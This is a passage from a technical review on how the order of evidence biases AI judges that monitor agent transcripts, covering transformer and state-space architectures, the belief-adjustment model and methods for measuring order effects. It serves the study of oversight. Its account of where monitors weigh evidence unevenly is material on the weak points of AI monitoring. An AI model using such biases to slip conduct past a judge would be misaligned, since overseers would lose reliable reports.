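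They then combined the mask with the encoding. With an ALiBi penalty, the influence of a token x places back after t layers is roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx)

The binomial coefficient C(t + x, x) counts the paths information can take through the layers from that token to the last token. It grows with distance while the exponential shrinks, and their product peaks about t/(e^m − 1) tokens before the end. With 32 layers and a penalty of 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to about 600, while keeping 32 layers but raising the penalty to 0.5 moves it to about 50. The formula leaves out residual connections, so it gives one peak instead of high influence at both ends.

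*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines the mask, the encoding and the residual connections in one theory. The researchers compared its predictions with the measured influence of each token in ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. The average error was 0.09 for their theory and 0.62 for the attention-only theory, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means predicting all the influence at the wrong end of the text.

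This is strong evidence about influence, meaning how much a small change to a token's vector changes the output, but weaker evidence about errors. A model might respond only slightly to the middle of a text and still answer questions about it correctly. Neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury tested whether low influence leads to wrong answers.

### Lost in the middle, and what came after

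*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provided direct evidence of errors. The researchers gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88.3% when it received only the right passage and 56.1% when it received none. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could score lower than it did with no passages.

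Even then, not every model showed the effect. In a simpler test, models had to find one random string in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect wherever the string was, while several other models again did worst when it was in the middle. Later studies reached different conclusions about whether the effect existed, particularly with inputs of around 100,000 tokens.

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, traced much of this disagreement to how researchers measured length. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, and the same document may fill one model's window but only a small part of another's. The team tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, filling between 6% and 100% of each. The U-shape was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window.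 Beyond that, accuracy on early text fell to or below the level for middle text, while accuracy on late text held up. With its window full, Llama-3-70B did best on late text and worst on early text.

An AI judge's position curve could therefore change with the length of the transcript. A 100,000-token transcript fills 78% of a 128,000-token window but 10% of a million-token one. If the pattern carries over to models with larger windows, a judge with the smaller window would favour late text, while one with the larger window would favour both ends. But the largest window in the experiment was 128,000 tokens, and the models are now old.

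Training also shapes the curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from random weights to recall lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items did better on the most recent of them, which also came up most often in training. Two versions of GPT-2 trained on both tasks had U-shaped accuracy. A larger Llama model trained on both recalled nearly everything, but started from both ends of the list.

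The preference for late items follows directly from what the training rewarded. The preference for early items is more surprising, because recalling a whole list makes every position equally important. The same training produced it in a recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, but not in T5, whose encoder lets every token draw on every other. Salvatore and colleagues also disrupted the layers that contain "attention sinks", in which the first token absorbs much of the attention regardless of its content. This removed the primacy effect and made recall of whole lists worse, but did not significantly affect recall of the last few items.

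Wu and colleagues found a similar mixture of causes in small networks that they trained to look up labels. When the right answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. A U-shape appeared only when the training examples put the answer at the beginning or the end. The architecture probably gives a model an initial bias, which training then strengthens, weakens or redirects. For example, Chowdhury found extra spikes of influence at the boundaries between documents in the trained version of Qwen2 but not in the untrained version, so the model must have learned to respond to those boundaries.

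### Models without attention, and hybrids

State-space models replace attention with a running state of fixed size, which they update after each token. In Mamba, the best-known design, each channel of the state follows a rule of the form

new state = A × old state + B × current token

where A is between 0 and 1. Every later token multiplies an earlier token's contribution by another A. If A stays at 0.99, 37% of a contribution remains after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. If A is 0.9999, 90% remains after 1,000. Mamba computes A from the text as it reads, so some tokens cause more forgetting than others.

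This rule suggests that state-space models should favour late text and that transformers should be more likely to favour early text. Behera, Solanki and Anand (2026) tested this in *Mixing Matters* by moving the passage with the answer through ten positions for 800 questions. They measured primacy as accuracy with the answer at the start minus accuracy with it in the middle, and recency as accuracy with it at the end minus accuracy with it in the middle. The table gives both in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

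| Model | Type | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | +5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | +7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) |
| Mamba 2.8B | State-space | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | +7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | State-space | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | +10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) |

All three models favoured the end, but only the transformer favoured the beginning. They were trained on the same data but differ in depth and positional encoding as well as attention. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models, a pure state-space model and a hybrid with some attention layers. Primacy was 0.8 points in the pure model and 2.7 in the hybrid, a difference of 1.9 (confidence interval −0.6 to 4.4). Attention may well have added some primacy, but the interval includes zero, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

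Other experiments have found primacy in state-space models. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. Recall was best for statements near the start and end of the list. When they blocked the first statement from passing through channels in which A stayed close to 1, recall of that statement fell sharply. Blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. The recency effect weakened when they inserted random tokens between the list and the question, which lowered recall, especially of the latest statements.

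*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers with three state-space or recurrent models on sequences of random tokens and found no consistent divide between the two groups. Mistral, a transformer, favoured late text, and Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured early text, the reverse of what one would expect from their architectures. The results may differ from those of Behera and colleagues because these tasks involved copying from random or very simple sequences, whereas Behera and colleagues used real questions.

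Hybrids are now common among open models, and they vary a lot. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) examined how three of them retrieve information. Qwen3.5 4B, which has one full attention layer for every three layers of another kind, fell within the range of ordinary transformers that use RoPE. Granite 4.0-H 1B, which has one for every nine, was at the edge of that range. The fact that an AI judge is a hybrid is therefore weak evidence about its position curve.

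The prompt can affect primacy as much as the architecture does. When Behera and colleagues repeated the question before and after the documents, the primacy of a state-space model rose from 0 to 10.3 points. A different template reduced the transformer's primacy from 7.0 points to 0.5. In the main experiment, the transformer's primacy exceeded that of the two state-space models by 5.3 and 7.0 points. A measured position curve therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and revising a judge's instructions could change it.

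### Is primacy unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that the causal mask makes primacy mathematically inevitable in autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. Their three theorems cover primacy, anchoring and the cost of removing order effects. If Theorem 1, "Primacy Bias Inevitability", proved what its name states, no judge could favour late evidence.

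The argument begins with positional privilege, which is all the attention a position receives from itself and later positions, added up over every layer. In a one-layer model with three tokens and even attention, the first token has a privilege of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83, the second 0.83 and the third 0.33. Yet all three have the same influence on the final vector, as the first row of the earlier table shows. Privilege doesn't measure influence on the verdict because it counts attention from every token, including tokens that contribute little to the answer.

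Lemma 1 states that privilege always falls from each position to the next. To prove it, Wu, Guo and Yiu subtract the privilege of a later position k from that of an earlier position j. The difference should have two parts:

- the attention that j receives before position k begins
- the difference between the attention that j and k receive from position k onward

The proof omits the second part, which is zero if later tokens attend equally to both positions but can be negative if they attend more to k. Suppose the second of three tokens gives 10% of its attention to the first and 90% to itself, and the third gives 5% to the first, 90% to the second and 5% to itself. The first token then has a privilege of 1.15 and the second 1.80, so the lemma is false in general.

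Theorem 1 depends only on comparing the first and last positions, and that comparison also holds in ordinary softmax attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so in every layer it receives a full unit of attention from itself, plus any from later tokens. The last token receives attention only from itself, and less than a full unit. But this difference follows from the causal mask and doesn't show that the first token matters more to the answer.

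The theorem states that for any model that meets three assumptions, some reordering of some input changes the probability of some output. The assumptions are that attention isn't trivial, that the model has a causal mask, and that the output depends on both the content and the position of tokens (A3). The proof supposes that reversing the input never changes the output and concludes that position has no effect, which contradicts A3. The theorem's conclusion therefore comes from A3, and the last step doesn't use the inequality about privilege.

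That step also has a gap, because a model could give the same output for every sequence and its reversal and still depend on position. For example, it might respond only to the middle item of three. Reversing A, B, C leaves B in the middle, but swapping A and B moves A there. The theorem is still true if it means that some reordering matters, because A3 already assumes this.

Even then, the result shows an order effect but not its direction, because *Bias by Necessity* defines primacy bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities for an input and its reversal. The judge in the earlier example with an order gap of +12 points shows recency, but under the paper's definition it has a primacy bias of 0.12. The theorem also doesn't restrict its inputs to exchangeable evidence, so a model that correctly distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" satisfies it.

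A causal mask also does not force a model to depend on the order of exchangeable evidence. A reader can apply Bayes' rule from left to right by keeping a running total, and a transformer could in principle learn to do this. Theorem 1 excludes, by assumption, a model that ignores position completely, but a model can use position to understand sentences and still weigh separate pieces of evidence equally.

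Theorem 2 concerns anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Wu, Guo and Yiu argue that because the question attends to the anchor, the anchor must pass some information to the answer. Attention does add something to the question's vector, but later layers can cancel it or leave it unused. Assuming 32 layers, an average attention of 0.05 and an entropy of 2 nats per layer (a nat is a unit of information larger than a bit), they calculate that the answer contains at least 3.2 nats of information about the anchor, which they call an order-of-magnitude estimate. But each question in their experiment had only two possible anchors, one low and one high, so the answer can contain at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the anchor.

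The experiments in *Bias by Necessity* support primacy better than its proofs do. Twelve models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, read eight sentences, one of which contained an irrelevant number, and then made numerical estimates. The irrelevant number had more effect when it came earlier, and an exponential decline explained 89% of the variation. This is a real primacy effect, but the experiments tested only one irrelevant number in a short text, so they don't show that all such models must favour early evidence.

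### Finding evidence and weighing it

A judge can go wrong about a piece of evidence in two ways. It may fail to retrieve the evidence, and score the transcript as if a complaint in the middle weren't there. Or it may retrieve the complaint, and even quote it, but let it count for too much or too little. A weight for each piece in the Bayesian sum makes the difference clear:

log-odds = prior log-odds + w₁ log LR₁ + w₂ log LR₂ + …

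For independent evidence, every weight w should be 1. A piece that the judge misses has a weight of 0, and one that it misjudges has some other wrong weight. In the earlier example, the passing test and the complaint have likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/2, and the correct answer is 67%.

| What happens to the earlier piece | Test last | Complaint last | Order gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 67% | 67% | 0 |
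| Half weight | 74% | 50% | +24 points |
| Missed | 80% | 33% | +47 points |

A judge in the middle row could pass any test of whether it had noticed both pieces of evidence. Most long-context tests only measure this kind of noticing. They hide one relevant passage among irrelevant ones and check whether the model finds it, so the model never has to weigh one relevant passage against another.

Unlike most researchers, Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a question about a fact it depended on. Depending on the model, reasoning accuracy was 72% to 82% when the model got the fact right and 35% to 52% when it got it wrong. When the model got the fact right, the position of the text made much less difference. They concluded that most position bias in reasoning comes from failing to retrieve the relevant text. That is plausible for these tasks, where all the relevant sentences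 were in one place and led to a definite answer. The experiment didn't test what happens when a model finds two conflicting pieces of evidence far apart.

In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per turn of a conversation, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Each occurrence should count equally in this task. They compared the models' preferences across many sequences to estimate the weight of each position, meaning how much a letter there affected the answer. When the models answered immediately, the first letters had slightly more weight than those in the middle, and the last letters had far more than either. When the same models could reason in writing first, the weights became nearly equal.

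The models had the same letters available whether they answered immediately or reasoned first, but the immediate answers lacked a correct total. In the written reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went through the letters again and wrote down running counts, which they then used in the final answer. Attention from the answer to the original letters stayed concentrated on those at the beginning and end, even though the weights had evened out. An attention map of the final step can therefore suggest a bias that the full computation has corrected.

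The models that answered immediately got worse over ten games in one conversation, even though they were told after each game whether their answer was right. Their recency also grew stronger, and they became more confident in their answers. These models were fairly small, the largest with about 35 billion parameters, and their immediate answers were often no better than guesses. Counting letters is also much simpler than judging conduct. But the experiment shows strong recency in models with a causal mask, which contradicts any claim that the mask must make early evidence count most.

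The form of the evidence can also change its weight. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares models' beliefs after they read the same coin-toss results as a written-out record or a summary count, then tests how far new results move those beliefs. If 32 of the first 64 tosses were heads and the next 16 are all heads, the overall share should rise from 50% to 60% in either format. In two Qwen models, a summary of 64 tosses had four to five times the weight of a written-out record of 64. Sixteen new results moved the estimate about twice as far when the text gave them as a count. When the new results continued the line of the old record, a Llama 3.1 model did not respond to them at all. Larger models were no closer to the correct weights, even at 397 billion parameters.

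## What the theories predict for AI judges

The architectural account traces order effects to the influence of each position in a text. Its predictions agree with those of the belief-adjustment model in some cases and conflict in others. Hogarth and Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model for people, so applying it to an AI judge requires first deciding what its variables correspond to in the judge.

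### Translating the variables

In the model, response mode depends on whether the judge starts each new score from the previous one. A judge that updates its score after every message judges step by step, and one that reads the whole transcript before its verdict judges at the end of the sequence. The clearest step-by-step case is a judge that reads a long transcript in chunks and carries only its score from one chunk to the next. A judge that scores every step without seeing its earlier scores, as in *Counsel*, has no previous score to adjust, so each of its scores is an end-of-sequence judgment on a slightly longer text.

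Written reasoning blurs the distinction further. A judge asked for one verdict may go through the transcript in order and revise its opinion as it writes, so that it reaches the verdict step by step. It may instead list the evidence on both sides and weigh it once. The reasoning can also present the evidence in a different order from the transcript, and belief adjustment would then depend on the order in the reasoning. In the letter-counting experiment by Xue and colleagues, written reasoning nearly removed the order effect. Igoe and colleagues moved one experimental result among four positions in a list of ten and found that matched models with and without written reasoning behaved alike. The instruction to reason therefore doesn't reliably indicate the response mode, and researchers would have to check the reasoning itself for interim opinions.

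Asking for an interim score might also have its own effect. Bessis and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated the second of two contrasting items more extremely if they had also rated the first. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the timing of the question also affects language models, but differently from people.

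How a judge encodes evidence depends on what it has to decide. Deciding whether the agent broke the policy calls for evaluation, in which each piece of evidence counts for or against the charge. Rating the quality of the agent's work calls for estimation, in which each piece moves the score toward that piece's own quality. A prompt to score concerning behaviour from 1 to 10 could produce either.

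A judge's starting belief can also affect how much early evidence of innocence counts. A judge that reads mostly harmless transcripts may reasonably start with a belief in misconduct close to 0. Under the contrast rule, negative evidence has a weight of αS, so evidence of innocence has almost no effect until something incriminating has raised S. If the judge starts at 0 and reads one exonerating piece rated −0.6 and one incriminating piece rated +0.6, it ends at 0.60 when the exonerating piece comes first, because that piece has no effect, and at 0.24 when it comes last.

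In estimation, a judge could avoid order effects by keeping a true running average, but this requires an accurate count of the steps. The second step of a transcript should move the average halfway to that step's rating, and the tenth should move it a tenth of the way. *Imprecise counting of observations in averaging tasks predicts primacy and recency effects* proposes that people's counts drift toward a typical value, so they overweight past information near the start of a sequence and new information near the end. Suppose that from the second step on, a judge always acts as if it were on the fifth. After ten steps, the first has 13% of the weight, the second 3% and the last 20%, when each should have 10%. Researchers could easily mistake this pattern for "lost in the middle", but the counting error would produce it even if the judge read every step perfectly.

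Complexity is much harder to apply to AI judges. It matters for people because their memory is limited, and a language model has no obvious equivalent of that limit. In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu contrast human working memory, which holds about four chunks of information, with a transformer's context window.

Their experiments with people also cast doubt on the human side of the comparison. They asked 175 people to estimate quantities while remembering either two or six digits. An irrelevant number influenced the estimates more when it came before the background information than when it came after, and this difference was larger when people had to remember six digits. A heavier mental load therefore strengthened primacy, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn expected complexity to produce recency. This doesn't refute them, because an irrelevant number isn't evidence, but it makes it risky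 to apply the label "complex" to AI judges without a separate test.

Hogarth and Einhorn measured the length of a series by counting pieces of evidence, while the position curves of language models depend on tokens and on how full the context window is. A short series of six large reports might fill the window, while a long series of forty one-line log entries makes a very short text.

Researchers first need to have the judge rate each piece of evidence alone, because those ratings determine whether the evidence is mixed or one-sided. A test result that researchers consider mildly favourable may lower the judge's score.

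These choices make it possible to explain almost any result afterwards. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* tried to apply the model to a game in which people inflate virtual balloons and risk bursting them. Players could have been evaluating or estimating, and updating after each pump, judging a series of pumps together, or switching between the two. Researchers who test AI judges should choose one way to apply the model before they see the scores.

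### A judge that can look back

The model describes someone who adjusts an opinion after each piece of evidence and carries only that opinion forward. A transformer judge that reads a full transcript can still draw on the early evidence when it produces the verdict, so it doesn't have to rely on an opinion it formed earlier.

A model can fail to use evidence properly even when that evidence is still available to it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that accuracy on multiple-choice problems fell sharply when the question and options came before the passage instead of after it. The models could still recall the options, so forgetting was not the main cause. Unfamiliarity with the format was not the main cause either, since five worked examples improved accuracy by only 3.1%. The causal mask may explain the drop, because options that come first can't draw on a passage that comes later.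 Theories that attribute human order effects to fading memory therefore don't explain this kind of failure well.

The mask also gives reason to doubt that each piece of evidence has a fixed rating, s(xₖ). If a transcript opens with a note that the test server is unreliable, the model can represent a later test failure as a server fault as soon as it reads the failure. If the note comes last, the model has to make the connection when it reads the note or reaches its verdict. Adelman's account of air defence officers, in which primacy occurs when they can explain away the latest information, may be closer to this process than a rule with fixed ratings.

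### Eight pieces of evidence

Suppose a judge evaluates a claim, starting from a belief of S₀ = 0.5, with α = β = 1. It reads four pieces of evidence rated +0.3 and four rated −0.3. Each positive piece multiplies the distance to certainty, 1 − S, by 0.7, and each negative piece multiplies S by 0.7. The last column converts the final belief to a mark from 1 to 10.

| Order | After four pieces | After all eight | Mark |
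|---|---|---|---|
| Four positive, then four negative | 0.88 | 0.21 | 2.9 |
| Four negative, then four positive | 0.12 | 0.79 | 8.1 |
| Alternating, ending on a negative | 0.43 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
| Alternating, ending on a positive | 0.57 | 0.58 | 6.2 |
| Any order, if the judge sums first and adjusts once | No score yet | 0.50 | 5.5 |

The order gap is 0.58 when the evidence comes in blocks and 0.17 when it alternates. In blocks, the first four pieces push belief far to one side, which gives the opposing pieces large weights. Alternation keeps belief near the middle, and each piece undoes much of the effect of the one before it.

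With twice as many pieces of evidence on each side and constant sensitivity, the gap grows to 0.89 when the evidence comes in blocks but only to 0.18 when it alternates. Evidence roughly alternates in the transcript of an agent that keeps making mistakes and correcting them, while a case file with separate arguments for each side presents it in blocks. The model therefore predicts much larger order effects for the case file, even if both contain the same amount of evidence.

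The result also depends on what the judge treats as one piece of evidence. If it reads each block as a single piece, rated at its average of +0.3 or −0.3, belief ends at 0.455 or 0.545, and the gap shrinks to 0.09. In a transcript, a piece could be a sentence, a message, a tool call or a whole episode, and the model has no rule for choosing.

### What the architectural account predicts

In the architectural account, each position in the text has a weight that multiplies the log-odds of the evidence there. In most transformers, the causal mask gives more weight to the beginning, while residual connections and positional encodings give more weight to the end. The best causal evidence comes from Herasimchyk and colleagues, who changed the strength of the attention layers in six models. Their theory correctly predicted the direction of the changes in primacy and recency in all 24 comparisons.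 However, the texts were 256 to 2,048 tokens long, which is short for a transcript.

If the curve is U-shaped and its two arms are equally high, swapping the first and second halves of the evidence has no effect, because both halves have the same total weight. The judge in the example would end at 0.5 for all four orders, even though it neglected everything in the middle. The bias would appear only in other arrangements, such as favourable evidence at both ends and unfavourable evidence in between. A judge with no order gap in a simple swap may therefore still be badly biased by position.

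In Wu and colleagues' theory, stacked layers favour the very first token, while Chowdhury's derivation puts the recency spike on the very last one. In a judge's prompt, both tokens usually belong to the instructions rather than the evidence, so moving the instructions from before the transcript to after it could change the order gap without changing the order of the evidence. Chowdhury also predicts a smaller U-shape within each section of text between boundary markers, so a fact in the middle of a long message might count for less than the same fact at its start or end. Belief adjustment predicts neither the effect of moving the instructions nor the U-shape within sections.

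*Bias by Necessity* also predicts that the advantage of early text grows with length. If attention is even, the gap in "privilege" between the first and last tokens grows roughly with the logarithm of the length, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens would increase it by about 60%. But privilege does not measure influence on the verdict, so the U-shaped theories are a better source of predictions.

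### Where the predictions conflict

In the table, the judge is a transformer that evaluates a claim. A short case has few pieces of evidence and fills little of the context window, while a long case has many and fills most of it. For one-sided evidence, primacy means that belief in the claim is higher when the strongest piece comes first, and recency means that it is higher when that piece comes last.

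| Case | Belief adjustment | Architectural account | Conflict, and what would count against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, mixed, running score | Recency | Small gap in either direction | Partial. Primacy counts against belief adjustment. A large gap that disappears with a final verdict counts against architecture. |
| Short, mixed, final verdict | Primacy if simple, recency if complex | Same direction as with a running score | Yes, if simple. The same direction in both modes counts against belief adjustment, and a reversal counts against architecture. |
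| Short, one-sided, running score | No effect | Higher belief with the strongest piece at either end | Yes. Any order effect counts against belief adjustment, and none counts against architecture. |
| Short, one-sided, final verdict | Primacy if simple, no effect if complex | Higher belief with the strongest piece at either end | Partial. Recency counts against belief adjustment, and no effect counts against architecture. |
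| Long, mixed, either mode | Pushed toward primacy | Recency | Possible. Primacy counts against architecture, but no direction clearly counts against belief adjustment. |
| Long, one-sided, either mode | Primacy | Recency | Yes. Recency counts against belief adjustment, and primacy counts against architecture. |

A running judge's earlier scores become part of the text it reads, and it may simply copy or resist them. Comparisons of running and final scores should therefore also test a final verdict with those same scores pasted into the prompt, which would show how much of the difference comes from reading them.

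The size of the gap is a sharper test than its direction. For one positive and one negative piece, belief adjustment predicts a gap of p × n, where p and n are the strengths of the two pieces. Researchers can measure both strengths by showing the judge each piece alone. Halving both should cut the gap to a quarter.

Position weights predict that the gap shrinks more slowly as the evidence weakens. If the earlier of two pieces of evidence gets half its proper weight, likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 give a gap of 33 percentage points, and ratios of 2 and 1/2, which are half as strong on the log scale, give 17. So if researchers halve the strength of the evidence and the gap falls by about half, the judge probably has a position bias. If the gap falls by three-quarters, the contrast rule is the better explanation.

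### Long, complex transcripts

The belief-adjustment model is least useful for long, complex transcripts, which are the ones that oversight of agents depends on most. Complexity should push the judge toward recency, and length should push it toward primacy. In the blocked example, the two effects cancel if sensitivity falls from 1 in the first block to about 0.44 in the second. If sensitivity falls to 0.2, the judge's final belief is 0.69 when the positive block comes first and 0.31 when it comes last, a gap of −0.37. Without an independent measure of sensitivity, the model can fit a gap in either direction.

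Language models don't tire as people do, but the shrinking influence of each new piece of evidence in a long series has a loose parallel in attention, because each piece gets a smaller share on average as the text grows. In a final verdict, this dilutes early and late evidence alike. With running scores, the judge first scores early pieces alongside few others and later pieces alongside many. If it also anchors on its earlier scores, early evidence should keep an advantage. A push toward primacy is therefore more plausible for running scores than for a final verdict, a distinction the original model doesn't make for long series.

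Researchers can estimate the decline in sensitivity by placing one piece of evidence at different points in otherwise neutral text. In Igoe and colleagues' experiment, four models changed their beliefs more when the evidence came first than when it came later. This result fits both declining sensitivity and an architectural bias toward early text, and a test with ten short items is weak evidence of how models handle a transcript of 100,000 tokens.

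A better way to separate the explanations is to give the same long transcript to two versions of a judge that are as similar as possible except in context window size. Belief adjustment predicts the same order gap for both, because the number of pieces of evidence and the complexity of the case stay the same. If the pattern that Veseli and colleagues found also applies to judgments, the version whose window is nearly full should show more recency.

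## How to measure an order effect

To test these predictions, a researcher needs versions of a case that differ only in the order of the evidence. Reordering the evidence may change what it means. The judge's scores may also vary so much between runs that random variation hides an order effect or is mistaken for one.

A basic test has six steps:

1. Collect cases with evidence on both sides, and list the pieces of evidence in each.
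2. Check that the pieces are exchangeable. Have people who don't know the purpose of the test read different versions and write down what happened, who knew what and how things ended. If their answers depend on the version, rewrite the case or drop it.
3. Have the judge score each case with no evidence, then with each piece alone. The differences show how strong the judge considers each piece.
4. Present every case in every order under test, with the same instructions, wording and answer format.
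5. Judge each version several times, in a new context each time, and mix the orders at random through the run.
6. Calculate the differences between orders within each case, then average them across cases.

Running each trial in a new context prevents earlier cases from affecting later ones. Bessis and colleagues ran every trial as a separate session and kept earlier messages only when a trial asked for two ratings. Mixing the orders protects against differences between the systems that run the judge. Bounite and Iklassov found that two running copies of one model, with identical settings, gave different results on up to 116 of 397 security tests. If each copy handled a different order, this difference would look like an order effect.

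The answer format can also bias the result. Huang (2026) points out in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* that "no" in a yes-or-no question is at once a verdict, a word and the last option. Huang's remedy is to flip every irrelevant feature in balanced pairs.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, applied the same principle to conflicting documents. Google's Gemma 4-e4b read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", one of them labelled as newer. Each test had four versions, which crossed the order of the documents with the word that carried the newer label. Let e₁ to e₄ be the model's log-odds for "Waterfall", which comes last in versions 1 and 4 and first in versions 2 and 3. Then

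position effect = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

A fixed preference for one word adds the same amount to all four terms, so it cancels out. The effect of the label also cancels out. The result is half the order gap. The effect favoured the first document under all ten combinations of headings and wording, but its size ranged from −0.17 to −0.88, so a good test uses several templates.

### Three measures

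Over N cases, the average **order gap** is

G = (1/N) × Σ [Sᵢ(last) − Sᵢ(first)]

Sᵢ is the judge's average score for case i when the evidence for the conclusion comes last or first. The score can be a mark, a probability or log-odds. Log-odds are better for comparing cases with different starting beliefs. If the judge answers without reasoning first, researchers can calculate its log-odds from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. This also removes the randomness of sampling one answer, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains.

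For verdicts, the **flip rate** is the share of cases in which reversing the evidence changes the verdict:

F = (cases whose verdict changes) / N

Changes in opposite directions cancel in the order gap but not in the flip rate, so the two can differ greatly. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the judge most affected by reversal. It changed 57.8% of its decisions but chose the first party only 51.3% of the time. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model that chose one statement from each pair had almost equal flip rates in two studies (8.8% and 8.5%), but it leaned toward the second statement in one study and had almost no overall preference in the other.

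**Position weights** show how much each place in the sequence counts. Researchers put the evidence in random orders across many cases and fit a regression:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

Here b is the judge's log-odds with no evidence, and xₖ is the strength of the piece in position k, measured as the judge's log-odds after reading that piece alone minus b. If the weights are equal, position makes no difference. If they are all 1, the judge's final log-odds also equal b plus the sum of the strengths.

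A judge can have equal weights and still combine evidence badly. Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an equal and opposite one and averaged the two orders, which removes any order effect. Even so, the belief of an untrained Qwen3 model without reasoning differed from the sum of its separate responses by 7.5 decibans, a factor of almost six in the odds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was 0.3 decibans. The regression also assumes that a piece's weight depends only on its place. Under the contrast rule, the weight also depends on the judge's current belief, so researchers testing that rule should add terms for combinations of pieces.

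### Finding neglect of the middle

A judge with a U-shaped bias can pass a reversal test, and the weights above show why. For K pieces, the log-odds in the original order minus the log-odds in the reversed order is the sum, over each pair of mirrored places k and m = K + 1 − k, of

(wₖ − wₘ) × (xₖ − xₘ)

Reversing the order of four pieces of evidence compares the weight of the first position with that of the fourth, and the second with the third, but doesn't compare an outer position with an inner one. With an odd number of pieces, the middle one doesn't move.

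Moving one key item through every place solves this problem. The other items should be neutral and stay in the same order. The weight at place k is then

wₖ = (log-odds with the key item at k − log-odds with a neutral item there instead) / x

where x is the strength of the key item alone. Suppose the key item has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the judge starts at 50%. The table gives the final belief of three imaginary judges with the item at each of five places.

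| Judge's weights | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 70% | 73% | 75% | 78% | 80% | +10 points |
| 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | 80% | 67% | 57% | 67% | 80% | 0 |

Igoe and colleagues ran into this problem when they moved one result through a list of ten. One of their trained models responded as strongly to the result in last place as in first, so comparing only those two places would have shown no difference. They instead compared first place with the average of the three later places they tested.

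This method needs controls, and Behera and colleagues used two. They moved a sham document as well as the document with the answer, and measured a primacy effect of only 0.5 percentage points for the sham (confidence interval −3.3 to 4.3). They also shuffled the irrelevant documents, which changed average accuracy by at most 2.3 points. A large effect in either control would have suggested that something other than the answer's position was affecting the curve.

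When every piece matters, researchers can rotate the whole sequence. Eight pieces have 40,320 possible orders, but eight rotations put each piece in each position once. Rotation mostly keeps neighbours together, so it helps to also rotate the reversed sequence. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used balanced rotations to study the order of the score options in a grading rubric. It compared ten judgments in balanced orders with ten in random orders and ten in one fixed order. The repeated judgments in the fixed order show how much judgments vary by chance.

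### Separating order from randomness

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much judges vary when they repeat a task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times and scored each answer alone 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons went against the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The average was 23.6% for about half the questions and 2.9% for the rest. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

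The separate scores were noisy too. One judge's scores for the same answer typically had a standard deviation of 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the score variation due to differences between answers, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan randomised the order of the two answers across the 50 runs, so the 13.6% includes any effect of candidate order and is not a clean baseline for an order test. Yagubyan reports that one judge favoured the first answer. The separate scores are a better measure of chance variation because there was no second answer to swap.

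A reversal test compares two single runs, so the right baseline is how often two runs in the same order disagree. Yagubyan's flip rate is lower because it is the share of runs that disagree with the majority. If 14% of runs go against the majority, two runs disagree 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

Bounite and Iklassov made this comparison for six of their judges. Pairs of runs disagreed 7% to 47% of the time when the evidence was in different random orders, and 0% to 2.8% of the time when it was in the same order. Comparing pairs also keeps the result from depending on the number of runs. The share of cases with at least one changed verdict rises with each added run, so using it to compare eleven orders with two repeats would exaggerate the effect of order.

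Flip rates are not very sensitive to small effects. Suppose a judge blocks an action with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same order disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two orders. Subtracting gives

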